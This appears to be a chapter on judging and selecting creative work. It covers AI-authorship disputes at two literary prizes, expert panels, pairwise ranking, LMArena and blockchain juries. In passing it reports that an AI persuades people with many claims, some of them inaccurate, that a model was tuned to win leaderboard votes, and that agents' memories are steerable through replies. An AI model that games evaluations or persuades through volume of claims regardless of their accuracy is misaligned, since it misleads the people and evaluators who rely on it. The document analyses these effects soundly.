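Most writers can offer as evidence only their drafts, notes, emails and the dates a word processor stores with each file. Nobody has signed these, so an investigator has to check the files for tampering and compare them with what other people remember. Investigators for two literary prizes had to do this in 2026.

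### Two disputed short-story prizes

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries in 2026. The prize's readers and judges reduced them to 200, then to 25, and finally to five regional winners (The Free Press, 2026). In May, after *Granta* magazine published the five stories, readers complained that some sounded machine-written. They ran the stories through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The Indian Express reported that Pangram rated two stories 100% AI-generated and another partly AI-generated. All the shortlisted writers stated that they had used no AI.

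Rausing (2026), *Granta*'s publisher, had one of the stories submitted to the chatbot Claude. It replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but also cited some unusually specific passages as evidence of a human author. Rausing warned that such criticism might itself reflect AI bias, and wrote that "perhaps we never will know" the truth. The magazine later ended its partnership with the prize, citing its editorial integrity, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026).

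The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, did not use AI detectors. Its director-general, Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that detectors make mistakes and that submitting unpublished entries to an outside program raises questions of consent and ownership. Until a reliable method existed, the prize would have to "operate on the principle of trust". The Foundation then spent a month interviewing all five winners, examining their working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulting the judges. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

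The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation in October. Literary Hub's *Here’s the 2026 shortlist for the Caine Prize for African Writing* (2026) reports that the prize is worth £10,000 and had attracted a record 407 entries from 27 countries. Days after the award, a journalist wrote in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had classed all of the winning story as AI-generated except a quotation from another author's poem. The writer denied using AI. In an interview reported in Mutsaka's *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), he suggested that the technology was biased against people writing about their own cultures. He also rejected the argument that a change in his style was suspicious, saying that writers can change a lot in five years.

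The organisers interviewed the writer, the judges and the journal that had first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the data stored with the drafts. The Caine Prize's *Press* page lists the findings: four successive Word documents, up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and no evidence of generative AI. The organisers let the award stand. For 2027, the prize will require publishers and shortlisted writers to make declarations about AI, and it will publish a procedure for handling future concerns.

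Some evidence supports the detector. Fleming's *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated* reports that the journalist told the BBC every earlier Caine winner she had tested "came out as 100% human". If so, the program does not simply flag African writing. The Indian Express reports that the company had found no earlier cases among Commonwealth winners, but NDTV's *The Curious Case Of An Award-Winning Story That Is Likely AI-Written* (2026) reports that it had also flagged the overall winner of 2025. On either account, it flagged no winner from 2012 to 2022, before chatbots were in common use.

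The company ran this small test on its own product. At five winners a year, the test covers about 55 stories, and a clean result on that many is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. If all 7,806 entries were human work, a program with that rate would wrongly flag about 390 of them, and one with a rate of one in a thousand would flag about eight. The errors might also mainly affect particular kinds of writer. Lefterescu (2026), in *Scriitor premiat, acuzat că ar fi folosit inteligența artificială*, cites a 2023 Stanford study in which seven detectors, not including Pangram, misclassified an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. He adds that the journalist cited tests showing few false alarms but acknowledged that independent evaluations of the program were still limited.

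Drafts show when words entered a file but not where the words came from, so interviews about the choices behind a story are a useful supplement. This limit applies to all such records and doesn't count against either writer. The records also vary with how people work. One of the Commonwealth winners said that he dictates to his phone and then makes light edits, which may leave fewer traces than typing successive drafts. An inquiry on this scale is feasible for a handful of winners but not for thousands of entrants, so it tends to begin with an accusation. Critics of both affairs have pointed out that the accused writers are mostly not white, a pattern that the Caine winner also raised in Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation* (2026).

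Neither inquiry set out to measure how good the stories were. At least seven people had read each winning Commonwealth story during the judging, and the Foundation continued to rely on their opinion. If either inquiry had ended differently, the writer could have lost the prize even though the story itself was unchanged.

### The reviewer: signed verdicts

A verdict about quality can also be signed. The company Sapien offers this service and describes it in *Proof of Quality*. A client supplies the work and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A panel of independent experts scores each item against the rubric, the system converts every response to a number from 0 to 100, and a consensus procedure combines the numbers into one score. For each item that reaches consensus, the system creates a signed record and adds it to a single fingerprint covering the whole project. It stores this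 fingerprint on a public blockchain, so anyone can later confirm that a record belongs to the project without trusting Sapien.

Sapien says that its clients want to know who reviewed an item and whether they can trust the review. A signature helps identify the reviewer, but the client still has to trust that the reviewers have the expertise they claim, that they read the work carefully and did not confer, and that the rubric describes what matters. To encourage careful work, an earlier Sapien design had contributors put up a deposit that they could lose if higher-ranked colleagues rejected their work. In 2026 the company announced in its newsletter, the Sapien Digest, that it no longer requires deposits on every project and now concentrates on validation that demands a high level of skill.

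The examples in Sapien's description include a radiologist's diagnosis and a security auditor's finding. Experts can disagree about these, but a fact could usually settle the matter. Disagreement about a story can be well founded and lasting, and a single consensus score hides it. If the consensus were a simple average, a story with scores of 98, 95, 60, 25 and 22 would get the same record as one that all five reviewers scored 60. An organiser looking for original work might well prefer the first story. Requiring reviewers to agree before a record exists could also leave the most divisive stories without one.

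### Spore.fun: attested agents and an unattested measure of worth

Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, combined attested execution with a selector. The team behind Phala Network, which rents out secure hardware, set it up as a contest for survival among AI agents. Each agent ran inside secure hardware, where it controlled its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and no human could intervene in its computation. When created, each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce, passing on its settings with random changes to, for example, how often it posted. If the coin did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself.

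Hu and Rong followed the experiment using blockchain records, 17,214 posts by the original agent and interviews with two developers. The reproduction rule worked as designed and produced two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025, only the original agent survived.

The coin's market performance was the only fitness score, and it depended heavily on factors outside the agents. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that speculators put money into two new coins almost at once. Traders known as snipers, some of them automated, watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought the first coins before ordinary buyers could. The developers spread the money over seven possible launches, which annoyed legitimate buyers, and then had agents try several launches and abandon any that looked suspicious. Other people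 could also influence what the agents wrote, because the agents stored every reply they received and drew on it in later posts. Secure hardware protects such a memory from the machine's owner, but not from misleading messages that arrive as ordinary replies.

Fourteen agents over five generations are too few to show what the selection favoured. The design is still instructive because the attestation was unrelated to the fitness score. The hardware could establish that an agent's posts were its own work, but whether the agent reproduced depended on how many people bought its coin. The coin's price measured demand, and even perfect hardware would not have made it a better measure of anything else. In the earlier equations, attestation changes neither Var *Q* nor Var *B*.

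### What a selector gains and loses

An attestation is either valid or invalid, so like any pass-or-fail verdict it gives no *gradient*, meaning it doesn't show which small changes would improve an agent. Requiring attestation may remove many entrants in the first round, but after that, selection will depend almost entirely on whatever else the organiser scores.

The requirement can also slow progress if honest entrants fail it. Suppose that 30 of the 100 stories lack a valid record for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as an old word processor. The organiser must then choose ten winners from 70, which lowers the selection intensity *i* from 1.755 to about 1.58 and reduces the improvement per round by a tenth. That is a modest loss if the contest is meant only for human authors or a certain class of agent. The requirement brings no benefit if the organiser cares only about the stories.

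Once a signature has value, people will try to get one without meeting its conditions. A person can sell a declaration of authorship, and a reviewer can sign hundreds of verdicts on stories she barely read. Attackers can steal signing keys, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure hardware, so a valid hardware signature is only as reliable as the chip's current security. A selector makes this worse, because an agent that finds an easy way to get signatures passes it on to its copies.

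Defenders of attestation can reply that measuring quality depends on it, even though it was never meant to measure quality itself. Suppose the average score rises from 6.1 in one round to 6.8 in the next. The stories may have improved, the agents may have found a new way to get higher scores without improving the stories, or the company that supplies the judge may have updated it overnight. Attestation can rule out the last explanation. The reference judge can then help separate the other two, which would be much harder if the scoring might also have changed between rounds. If the organiser replaces the judge on purpose, the signed record shows exactly when, and scoring some old stories with both versions shows how far the scale has moved.

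Signatures also attach a name to each decision. Without a name, a score of 9 for a dull story only adds noise to the data. When reviewers sign their scores, the organiser can compare each person's record with the reference judge's verdicts and ask a reviewer why she keeps scoring one agent's stories two points too high.

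## Human judges: panels, comparisons and public votes

A signature on a verdict identifies the reviewer, but the verdict's reliability depends on how well the reviewer read the work. People are the obvious evaluators of stories, because quality means what readers care about. An organiser can ask a panel of experts to mark the stories, ask readers which of two stories they prefer, or hold a public vote.

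### The consensual assessment technique

Creativity researchers have a standard procedure for expert panels, the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. A work counts as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is, so the technique needs no definition of creativity. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes a passage in which Amabile and Pillemer defend this reliance on subjective opinion by pointing out that creativity in the real world depends on it too.

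*A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) lists the rules of the consensual assessment technique. Judges must know the field. They work alone, without training, discussion or specific guidance, and each sees the works in a different random order. They compare the works with one another, not with the masterpieces of the field, so an art student's work is judged only against that of other art students. When researchers try a new kind of task, the judges also rate qualities such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so that the researchers can check whether the creativity ratings measure something separate from these qualities.

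*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to 205 short science-fiction poems, which students had about ten minutes to write. Ten published poets were asked to read all the poems twice, sorting them into low, medium and high the first time and marking them from 1 to 6 the second time. They had to spread their marks roughly evenly over the six levels but did not have to explain them. The even spread would also suit a selector, because it stops thirty stories from sharing the top mark.

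The usual measure of agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between judges and with the number of judges. Researchers generally want at least 0.7, and the poets reached 0.83. Alpha ignores differences in harshness, which do not affect the ranking if every judge reads every story. If the judges divide the stories between them, those that go to a harsh judge get unfairly low scores, and the organiser has to correct for this.

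### How many judges a panel needs

Averaging more verdicts makes a panel more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. Let *r* be the reliability of one judge, meaning the share of the variance in her marks that comes from differences any similar judge would also see. The remaining share, 1 − *r*, is her own noise. Averaging *k* independent judges leaves the shared part alone and divides the noise by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

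*R* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.3, a panel of five judges has a reliability of 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, and a panel of ten has 3/3.7, or 0.81. A value of 0.3 is realistic for poetry, since the poets' alpha implies about 0.33 for a single poet. Some tasks are easier to judge. In *Behavioral differentiation during the AIGC image generation waiting period*, a study of conceptual design, single-judge reliability among five experts was 0.67 for originality and 0.77 for refinement.

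If the judges share no bias, the correlation between the panel's average score and quality is the square root of *R*. The expected quality of the story the panel scores highest out of 100 is then 2.51 times that correlation, in standard deviations above the stories' average quality.

| Judges per story | Reliability | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 2.07 |
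| 10 | 0.81 | 2.26 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 2.40 |

Most of the benefit of adding judges comes from the first few. An organiser who can pay for 500 readings and needs one winner does better with five judges on each of 100 stories (2.07) than with one on each of 500 (1.66) or ten on each of 50 (2.03). In the repeated contest, by contrast, the same money often brings more progress when spent on extra rounds, even though the scores are noisier.

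The formula treats everything the judges have in common as signal, including their shared mistakes. Suppose a third of the shared variance comes from the judges' shared fondness for ornate vocabulary. Ten judges would still have a reliability of 0.81, but the expected quality of their winner would fall from 2.26 to 1.85. Even an unlimited number of judges could not raise it above 2.05.

Discussion between judges also undermines the calculation, because the formula assumes that their errors are independent, and one persuasive judge can sway the whole panel. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes an essay on book prizes in which Makkai writes that judges usually communicate and often define their own criteria at some point. Discussion may still improve a verdict if one judge points out something the others missed, so an organiser can collect independent marks first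 and let the judges talk afterwards.

### Panels that agree internally and differ from each other

Kaufman and colleagues also gave the poems to 106 college students, whose alpha was 0.94, higher than the poets'. The difference came from the size of the group, because the average of enough judges can be very consistent even when the individual judges are not. Adjusted to ten judges, the students' alpha dropped to 0.58, which implies a reliability of only about 0.12 for one student.

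The students' and poets' average marks were only weakly correlated, at about 0.22. Correcting for the noise in both panels raises the correlation only to about 0.24, which suggests that the students were consistently judging something different from what the poets judged. If the poets' marks define quality, the students' favourite among 100 such poems would be expected to be only 0.54 standard deviations better than average.

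That doesn't make the students wrong. Kaufman and colleagues compare the Academy Awards, which experts decide, with popular film awards, and suggest that a studio predicting ticket sales might prefer the public's opinion. They also warn that experts can share inappropriate standards or a bias. An organiser therefore has to decide whose judgement counts before calculating reliability.

How closely non-experts agree with experts depends on the kind of work being judged. Cseh and Jeffries cite studies in which novices' ratings were closer to experts' for short stories than for poems, and the two groups' ratings of films correlated very highly. In another study they cite, people with intermediate training could stand in for experts on a writing task but not on an engineering design task. A short story contest could therefore reasonably use a panel of keen, well-read amateurs to save money, but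 the organiser should compare the panel's ratings with experts' on a sample of stories.

Experts can also reject work that other experts admired. In 1975 a man named Ross retyped *Steps*, a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the National Book Award, and submitted it under another name. The publisher Houghton Mifflin praised the style but replied that the book "doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole". Perhaps the author's name had helped the novel's reputation, or perhaps the publisher's readers misjudged it. We can't tell which from one rejection, but the case is a good reason to hide names from a panel.

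### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of its papers, so this level of disagreement meant that each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, that share would have been nearly 80%.

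The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process ran again. They also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary.

This is awkward for a selector, which keeps only a small group at the top. Committees can agree on most papers because many are clearly too weak, but the choice among the better ones depends heavily on the reviewers. Late in the story contest, nearly all the stories would be the kind that divided the committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later found no relationship between reviewers' scores and citations among the accepted papers, though they did find one among the rejected papers. Although citations are also a poor measure of quality, the result is consistent with scores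 that can separate bad work from good but can't rank the good work.

### Agreement about passages and disagreement about texts

Judges might agree more if they had to point to particular faults. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tested this with "slop", a popular word for poor, generic writing that seems to come from AI. They asked 19 people from fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it, and turned the definitions into seven kinds of fault, including irrelevance, thin content, factual errors and an unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to questions, decided whether each text was slop overall, and then marked the faulty passages. The study compared their verdicts on 45 articles and ten answers that all three had read.

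The editors often marked the same passages. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of one editor's marked passages overlapped with another's. Their overall verdicts, however, hardly agreed. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. A measure better suited to uncommon labels gave 0.07 to 0.21. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the passage figures are not corrected for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will overlap by accident.

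Even so, texts with more marked passages were more likely to be judged slop, with a correlation of 0.63. The faults that best predicted this verdict depended on the type of text. For news, they included irrelevance, poor coherence and tone, whereas for short answers they were factual errors and bad structure. Two editors can thus see the same clumsy paragraph in a story and disagree about whether it ruins the story. The marked passages are useful to an organiser who wants to repair stories, but selecting stories requires a single score for each. Someone must then decide how much each fault counts, and editors disagree about that too.

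### Choosing between two works

Many people find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to give either a mark. The organiser can collect such choices and use the Bradley-Terry model to turn them into a ranking. The model gives each story *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(*A* beats *B*) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)).

Suppose that 30 readers compare stories A and B, and 20 choose A. Another 30 compare B and C, and 20 choose B. The odds are 2 to 1 in both cases, so A's strength exceeds B's by log 2, or 0.69, and B's exceeds C's by the same amount. The model then predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A against C, or an 80% chance that a reader prefers A, although nobody has compared the two. An organiser with 100 stories therefore does not need to compare all 4,950 possible pairs. Ten comparisons per story, or 500 in total, can give a usable ranking if the pairs link all the stories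 together. But each comparison requires reading two stories, so this takes as much reading as marking every story ten times.

The prediction fails if quality isn't a single scale. If most readers who compare A and C prefer C, no set of strengths can fit all three results. This can happen when readers judge one pair on plot and another on style, or when different groups of readers judge different pairs.

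The model also estimates only differences between strengths, so if every story in a new round is worse by the same amount, the estimates do not change. To see whether the stories are improving from round to round, the organiser has to mix some earlier stories into the new comparisons without telling the judges which they are.

### Comparisons and rubrics in JudgmentBench

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested pairwise comparison against rubric scoring on legal work. Fifty-one lawyers evaluated AI-written documents for 30 tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement. For some tasks a lawyer scored three documents with a rubric written by legal experts, and for others she compared three in pairs. The documents had three intended levels of quality, so the researchers could check how well each method recovered that order.

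The pooled comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with this order, against 0.150 for the rubric scores. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 minutes for each rubric score.

The 0.908 is a result for the group, not for individual lawyers. In a single comparison, a lawyer preferred the intended better document 66.9% of the time, while single rubric scores put the pair in the right order 54.2% of the time. Each task had about 17 verdicts on each pair of levels. If 17 judges are each right 67% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling can therefore produce a nearly perfect ranking from modestly accurate judges, as long as most of them are right more often than not.

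The intended levels are the main weakness of the result. One language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote every document and was told to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions at once, including completeness, precision and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but real documents are more mixed, with deep analysis next to careless wording. The better documents were also nearly always longer, so choosing the longer of two would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time.

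To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent documents' share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent documents would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length, and length accounts for about two-thirds of their original advantage over chance. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis can cover more. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length.

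The results by experience give another reason to doubt that the intended order measured legal quality. Lawyers with at most three years in practice chose the document intended to be better in 74.6% of comparisons, and those with twenty or more years did so in 55.7%. The least experienced group was small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But senior lawyers should have recovered the intended order at least as well as junior ones if it were a good measure of quality. The study therefore gives good evidence that comparisons quickly detect a consistent difference, but weaker evidence that they detect quality. The story contest's fixed limit of 1,000 words guards against excess length, but not against other features that catch a reader's eye.

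### Public voting arenas

Voting arenas apply paired comparison on a much larger scale. In the best known, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a public ranking, in which a lead of 120 points corresponds to odds of 2 to 1 that the higher-ranked model wins a vote. Visitors choose their own requests, so it is hard to prepare a model for the test in advance, but nobody checks whether they know the subject.

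*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticized how companies used the arena. Some developers could test several private versions of a model and make only the best performer public. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. It also argued that a few large companies received far more of the arena's voting data than others and could use it to tune their models to the voters' preferences.

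Selective submission is best-of-*n* sampling, so the winner's curse applies. If 27 versions are equally good and the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is. This small advantage, worth 53% of votes instead of 50%, disappears as new votes arrive. If the versions differ in how well they please voters, the advantage lasts, because new voters of the same kind will also prefer the winning version. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental version of a Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower.

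The arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures and rejected the charge of unfairness. They replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and that any developer could submit more versions. They agreed that Meta should have made its use of a customised model clearer, and they tightened their rules. The project became a venture-funded company that year. It can now correct its rankings statistically for the length and formatting of answers, the two most obvious ways of pleasing voters, but it cannot correct for features that nobody has thought to measure.

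### Cost, fatigue and changing taste

Using human judges to select among thousands of entries is expensive. Shaib and colleagues paid their copy-editors $35 to $45 an hour, and a news article of about 870 words took 10 to 15 minutes to annotate. At those rates, having one editor annotate each of the 5,000 stories in a fifty-round contest would take 830 to 1,250 hours and cost roughly $29,000 to $56,000. Simple marks would cost less than annotation, but a panel of five would multiply the cost by five.

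Tired judges also become less consistent. Cseh and Jeffries report signs from Amabile's early work that judges agreed less as they spent longer on the task. They found no study of how many works a judge can usefully compare at once, although in one research project each judge seems to have given more than 3,500 ratings. An organiser can limit fatigue by giving each judge a small batch, and can repeat a few stories to check whether her marks have drifted.

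In interactive evolution, a person does the selecting, and fatigue has been the main obstacle. Picbreeder, a website that researchers launched in the late 2000s, shows visitors a screen of small abstract images and breeds new ones from those they pick. A visitor who gets tired can publish a favourite for someone else to continue from. Many short sessions thus add up to a long line of descent, which produced recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. Woolley and Stanley later tried to breed some of the same images automatically, by rewarding similarity to the finished picture, and mostly failed. The visitors had kept images because they found them interesting, including some that looked nothing like their later descendants.

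This method works less well for stories, because a visitor can look over fifteen images in a few seconds, but reading fifteen stories at four minutes each takes an hour. Picbreeder also had no common goal to test the results against, so its success shows that people can find interesting work together but doesn't show that they can reliably choose the best of it.

Taste also changes. Kaufman and colleagues accept that later generations may revise an expert panel's verdict, especially on the most original work. In a contest, taste can change much faster, because the selector gives judges many more entries like the ones they last preferred. An ambiguous ending may seem fresh in the first story and tiresome by the fiftieth. Judges eventually tire of a trick, which reduces bias to some extent but makes scores from different rounds hard to compare.

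### Winning approval without quality

A persuasive text can also lead human judges to err in the same direction. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

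The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%.

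Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense that they had learned a lot. A participant who gave a high mark for argument or information could therefore have been rewarding the number of claims rather than their accuracy.

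The approval also affected how much people donated. In a further experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for a charity, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

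These results show that people's immediate approval can follow a feature other than quality, and that they may not notice. If judges give higher marks for dense, confident detail whether or not it serves the story, selection will favour it. The results don't show that AI can persuade a jury to like a bad story, because these persuaders were instructed to change people's minds and the opinions were about policy, not fiction.

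One remedy is to ask for the verdict later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the effect had faded, but waiting would not have changed which side won. For stories, the organiser could ask readers after a month which ones they remember and would recommend. At a month per round, a fifty-round contest would take more than four years, so delayed verdicts are better suited to the reference judge.

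## Juries paid for their votes

Judges on an ordinary panel earn the same fee, or nothing, however they vote. This works if the organiser knows them and can stop inviting the careless ones, but it works badly if they are anonymous strangers who could vote without reading the stories. A *paid jury* tries to solve this problem by making its members gain or lose money according to how their votes compare with other members' votes. Most working examples run on blockchains, where a smart contract (a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules) needs a service, usually called an *oracle*, to supply information about events in the outside world.

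### A dispute in Kleros

In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) credit an online court called Kleros with pioneering this approach. Suppose a magazine locks $500 in a smart contract to pay for a story, then refuses to release the money because it finds the story poor. The writer objects, and the case goes to Kleros.

People who want to serve as jurors first stake some of Kleros's own tokens, which means depositing tokens they can lose. The court draws jurors at random, typically three to begin with, and a person who has staked twice as much is twice as likely to be drawn. Each juror reads the story and the two sides' arguments, then votes for one side. Some courts keep votes secret until everyone has voted, so that late voters can't copy early ones.

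Jurors' pay depends on whether they vote with the majority. Suppose three jurors each stand to earn a $10 fee and have 100 tokens at risk, and two vote for the writer and one for the magazine. The dissenter loses the fee and the tokens. The other two split both, so each ends up with $15 and 50 extra tokens.

Either side can appeal by paying for a larger jury. Each new jury has twice as many members as the last, plus one, so the sizes run 3, 7, 15, 31. The first three jurors' pay depends on the final ruling, so they have a reason to vote for the side they expect to win after any appeals. If the seven new jurors side with the magazine and nobody appeals again, the original dissenter collects all $30 and the 200 tokens that the other two lose.

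The designers hope that the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who have to make matching choices without talking tend to pick whatever stands out, which economists call a *Schelling point*. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain betting markets, accepts that this often works but compares the incentive to a Keynesian beauty contest, an imagined newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose, whatever they think of the faces.

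### A claim in UMA's optimistic oracle

UMA, another blockchain project, settles most questions without a jury. Its best-known user is Polymarket, a betting platform where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. When the event is over, somebody asserts the outcome and posts a bond, typically $750 according to the trading site NexusFi. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond against the assertion during a challenge window, usually two hours on Polymarket. If nobody does, UMA accepts the assertion as true and the contract pays out. UMA calls the system "optimistic" for this reason.

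A challenge can lead to a new assertion, and if someone challenges that too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's token. They submit sealed votes, weighted by the number of tokens they have staked, and reveal them later. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the length of this vote as 48 to 96 hours. Holders who voted for the losing answer forfeit part of their stake. The system's security rests on the claim that buying enough tokens to force a false answer would cost more than the false answer could earn.

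Challenges are rare. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025, or about 0.4%. But the disputed markets had about $972 million in trading volume.

### Contested rulings on Polymarket

One famous dispute was over the meaning of the word "suit". More than $200 million changed hands over a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it wasn't a matching set and he wore no tie. Wen and colleagues recount that traders proposed and challenged both answers before the token holders ruled "No". One of UMA's founders rejected accusations of manipulation. More evidence could not have settled the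 dispute, because everyone could see what Zelenskyy had worn.

Another dispute was about timing. The company Strategy, a large holder of bitcoin, disclosed on 1 June 2026 that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. A contract on whether it would sell any by 31 May had drawn over $60 million in trading, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle*. Traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that the sale had happened in time. On the day of the disclosure, Polymarket added a note to the market's page saying that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then went to "No". One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no choice because they had to apply the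 rules as Polymarket wrote them. If he is right, Polymarket's note had already decided the outcome before the vote.

Two weeks later, traders disagreed about whether a memorandum between the United States and Iran was a "permanent peace deal". The memorandum included a 60-day ceasefire and left the nuclear programme open to negotiation. Trading on whether and when the two countries would sign a deal totalled $345 million, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The contract for 15 June accounted for more than $120 million of that. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that over 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes" while voting was still open. In a smaller case, 87% of the vote was for counting a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government as a deal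 between Israel and Hezbollah, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*.

These votes were far more one-sided than the arguments about them. The written rules may have favoured one answer. But voters who lose money for being in the minority will also vote for whichever answer looks likely to win, so a 99% vote doesn't imply 99% confidence.

A few holders can strongly influence which answer looks likely to win. *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. If large holders visibly back a wrong answer early, others may be afraid to vote for the right one, and the paper gives as an example a 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions*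 later found that nine anonymous wallets had effectively gained control over the most contested bets. Some voters also have money on the result. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that about one dispute in five included a voter with a stake in the outcome.

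In August 2025, UMA adopted a proposal, UMIP-189, that lets only approved parties assert outcomes for Polymarket's markets, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). This may prevent careless or dishonest assertions, but disputes still go to the token vote, as OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* confirms for the managed version of the oracle. By Bloomberg's count, the number of contracts decided through the dispute process rose from 79 in one month to 230 in April 2026. Trading also grew over that period, so the increase doesn't prove that the change failed. In July 2026, a lawsuit alleged that the process was open to manipulation, according to Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026).

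Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could do the voters' job. They gave five models 259 resolved disputes and told them to search the web only for information from before each decision. The best model matched the final ruling in 89.6% of cases and the worst in 71.4%. Only the instruction enforced the date limit, so some models may have seen later reports of the outcome. The test also counted agreement with UMA as success, so a model that repeated a mistaken ruling was scored as correct.

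### ERC-8183 and its single evaluator

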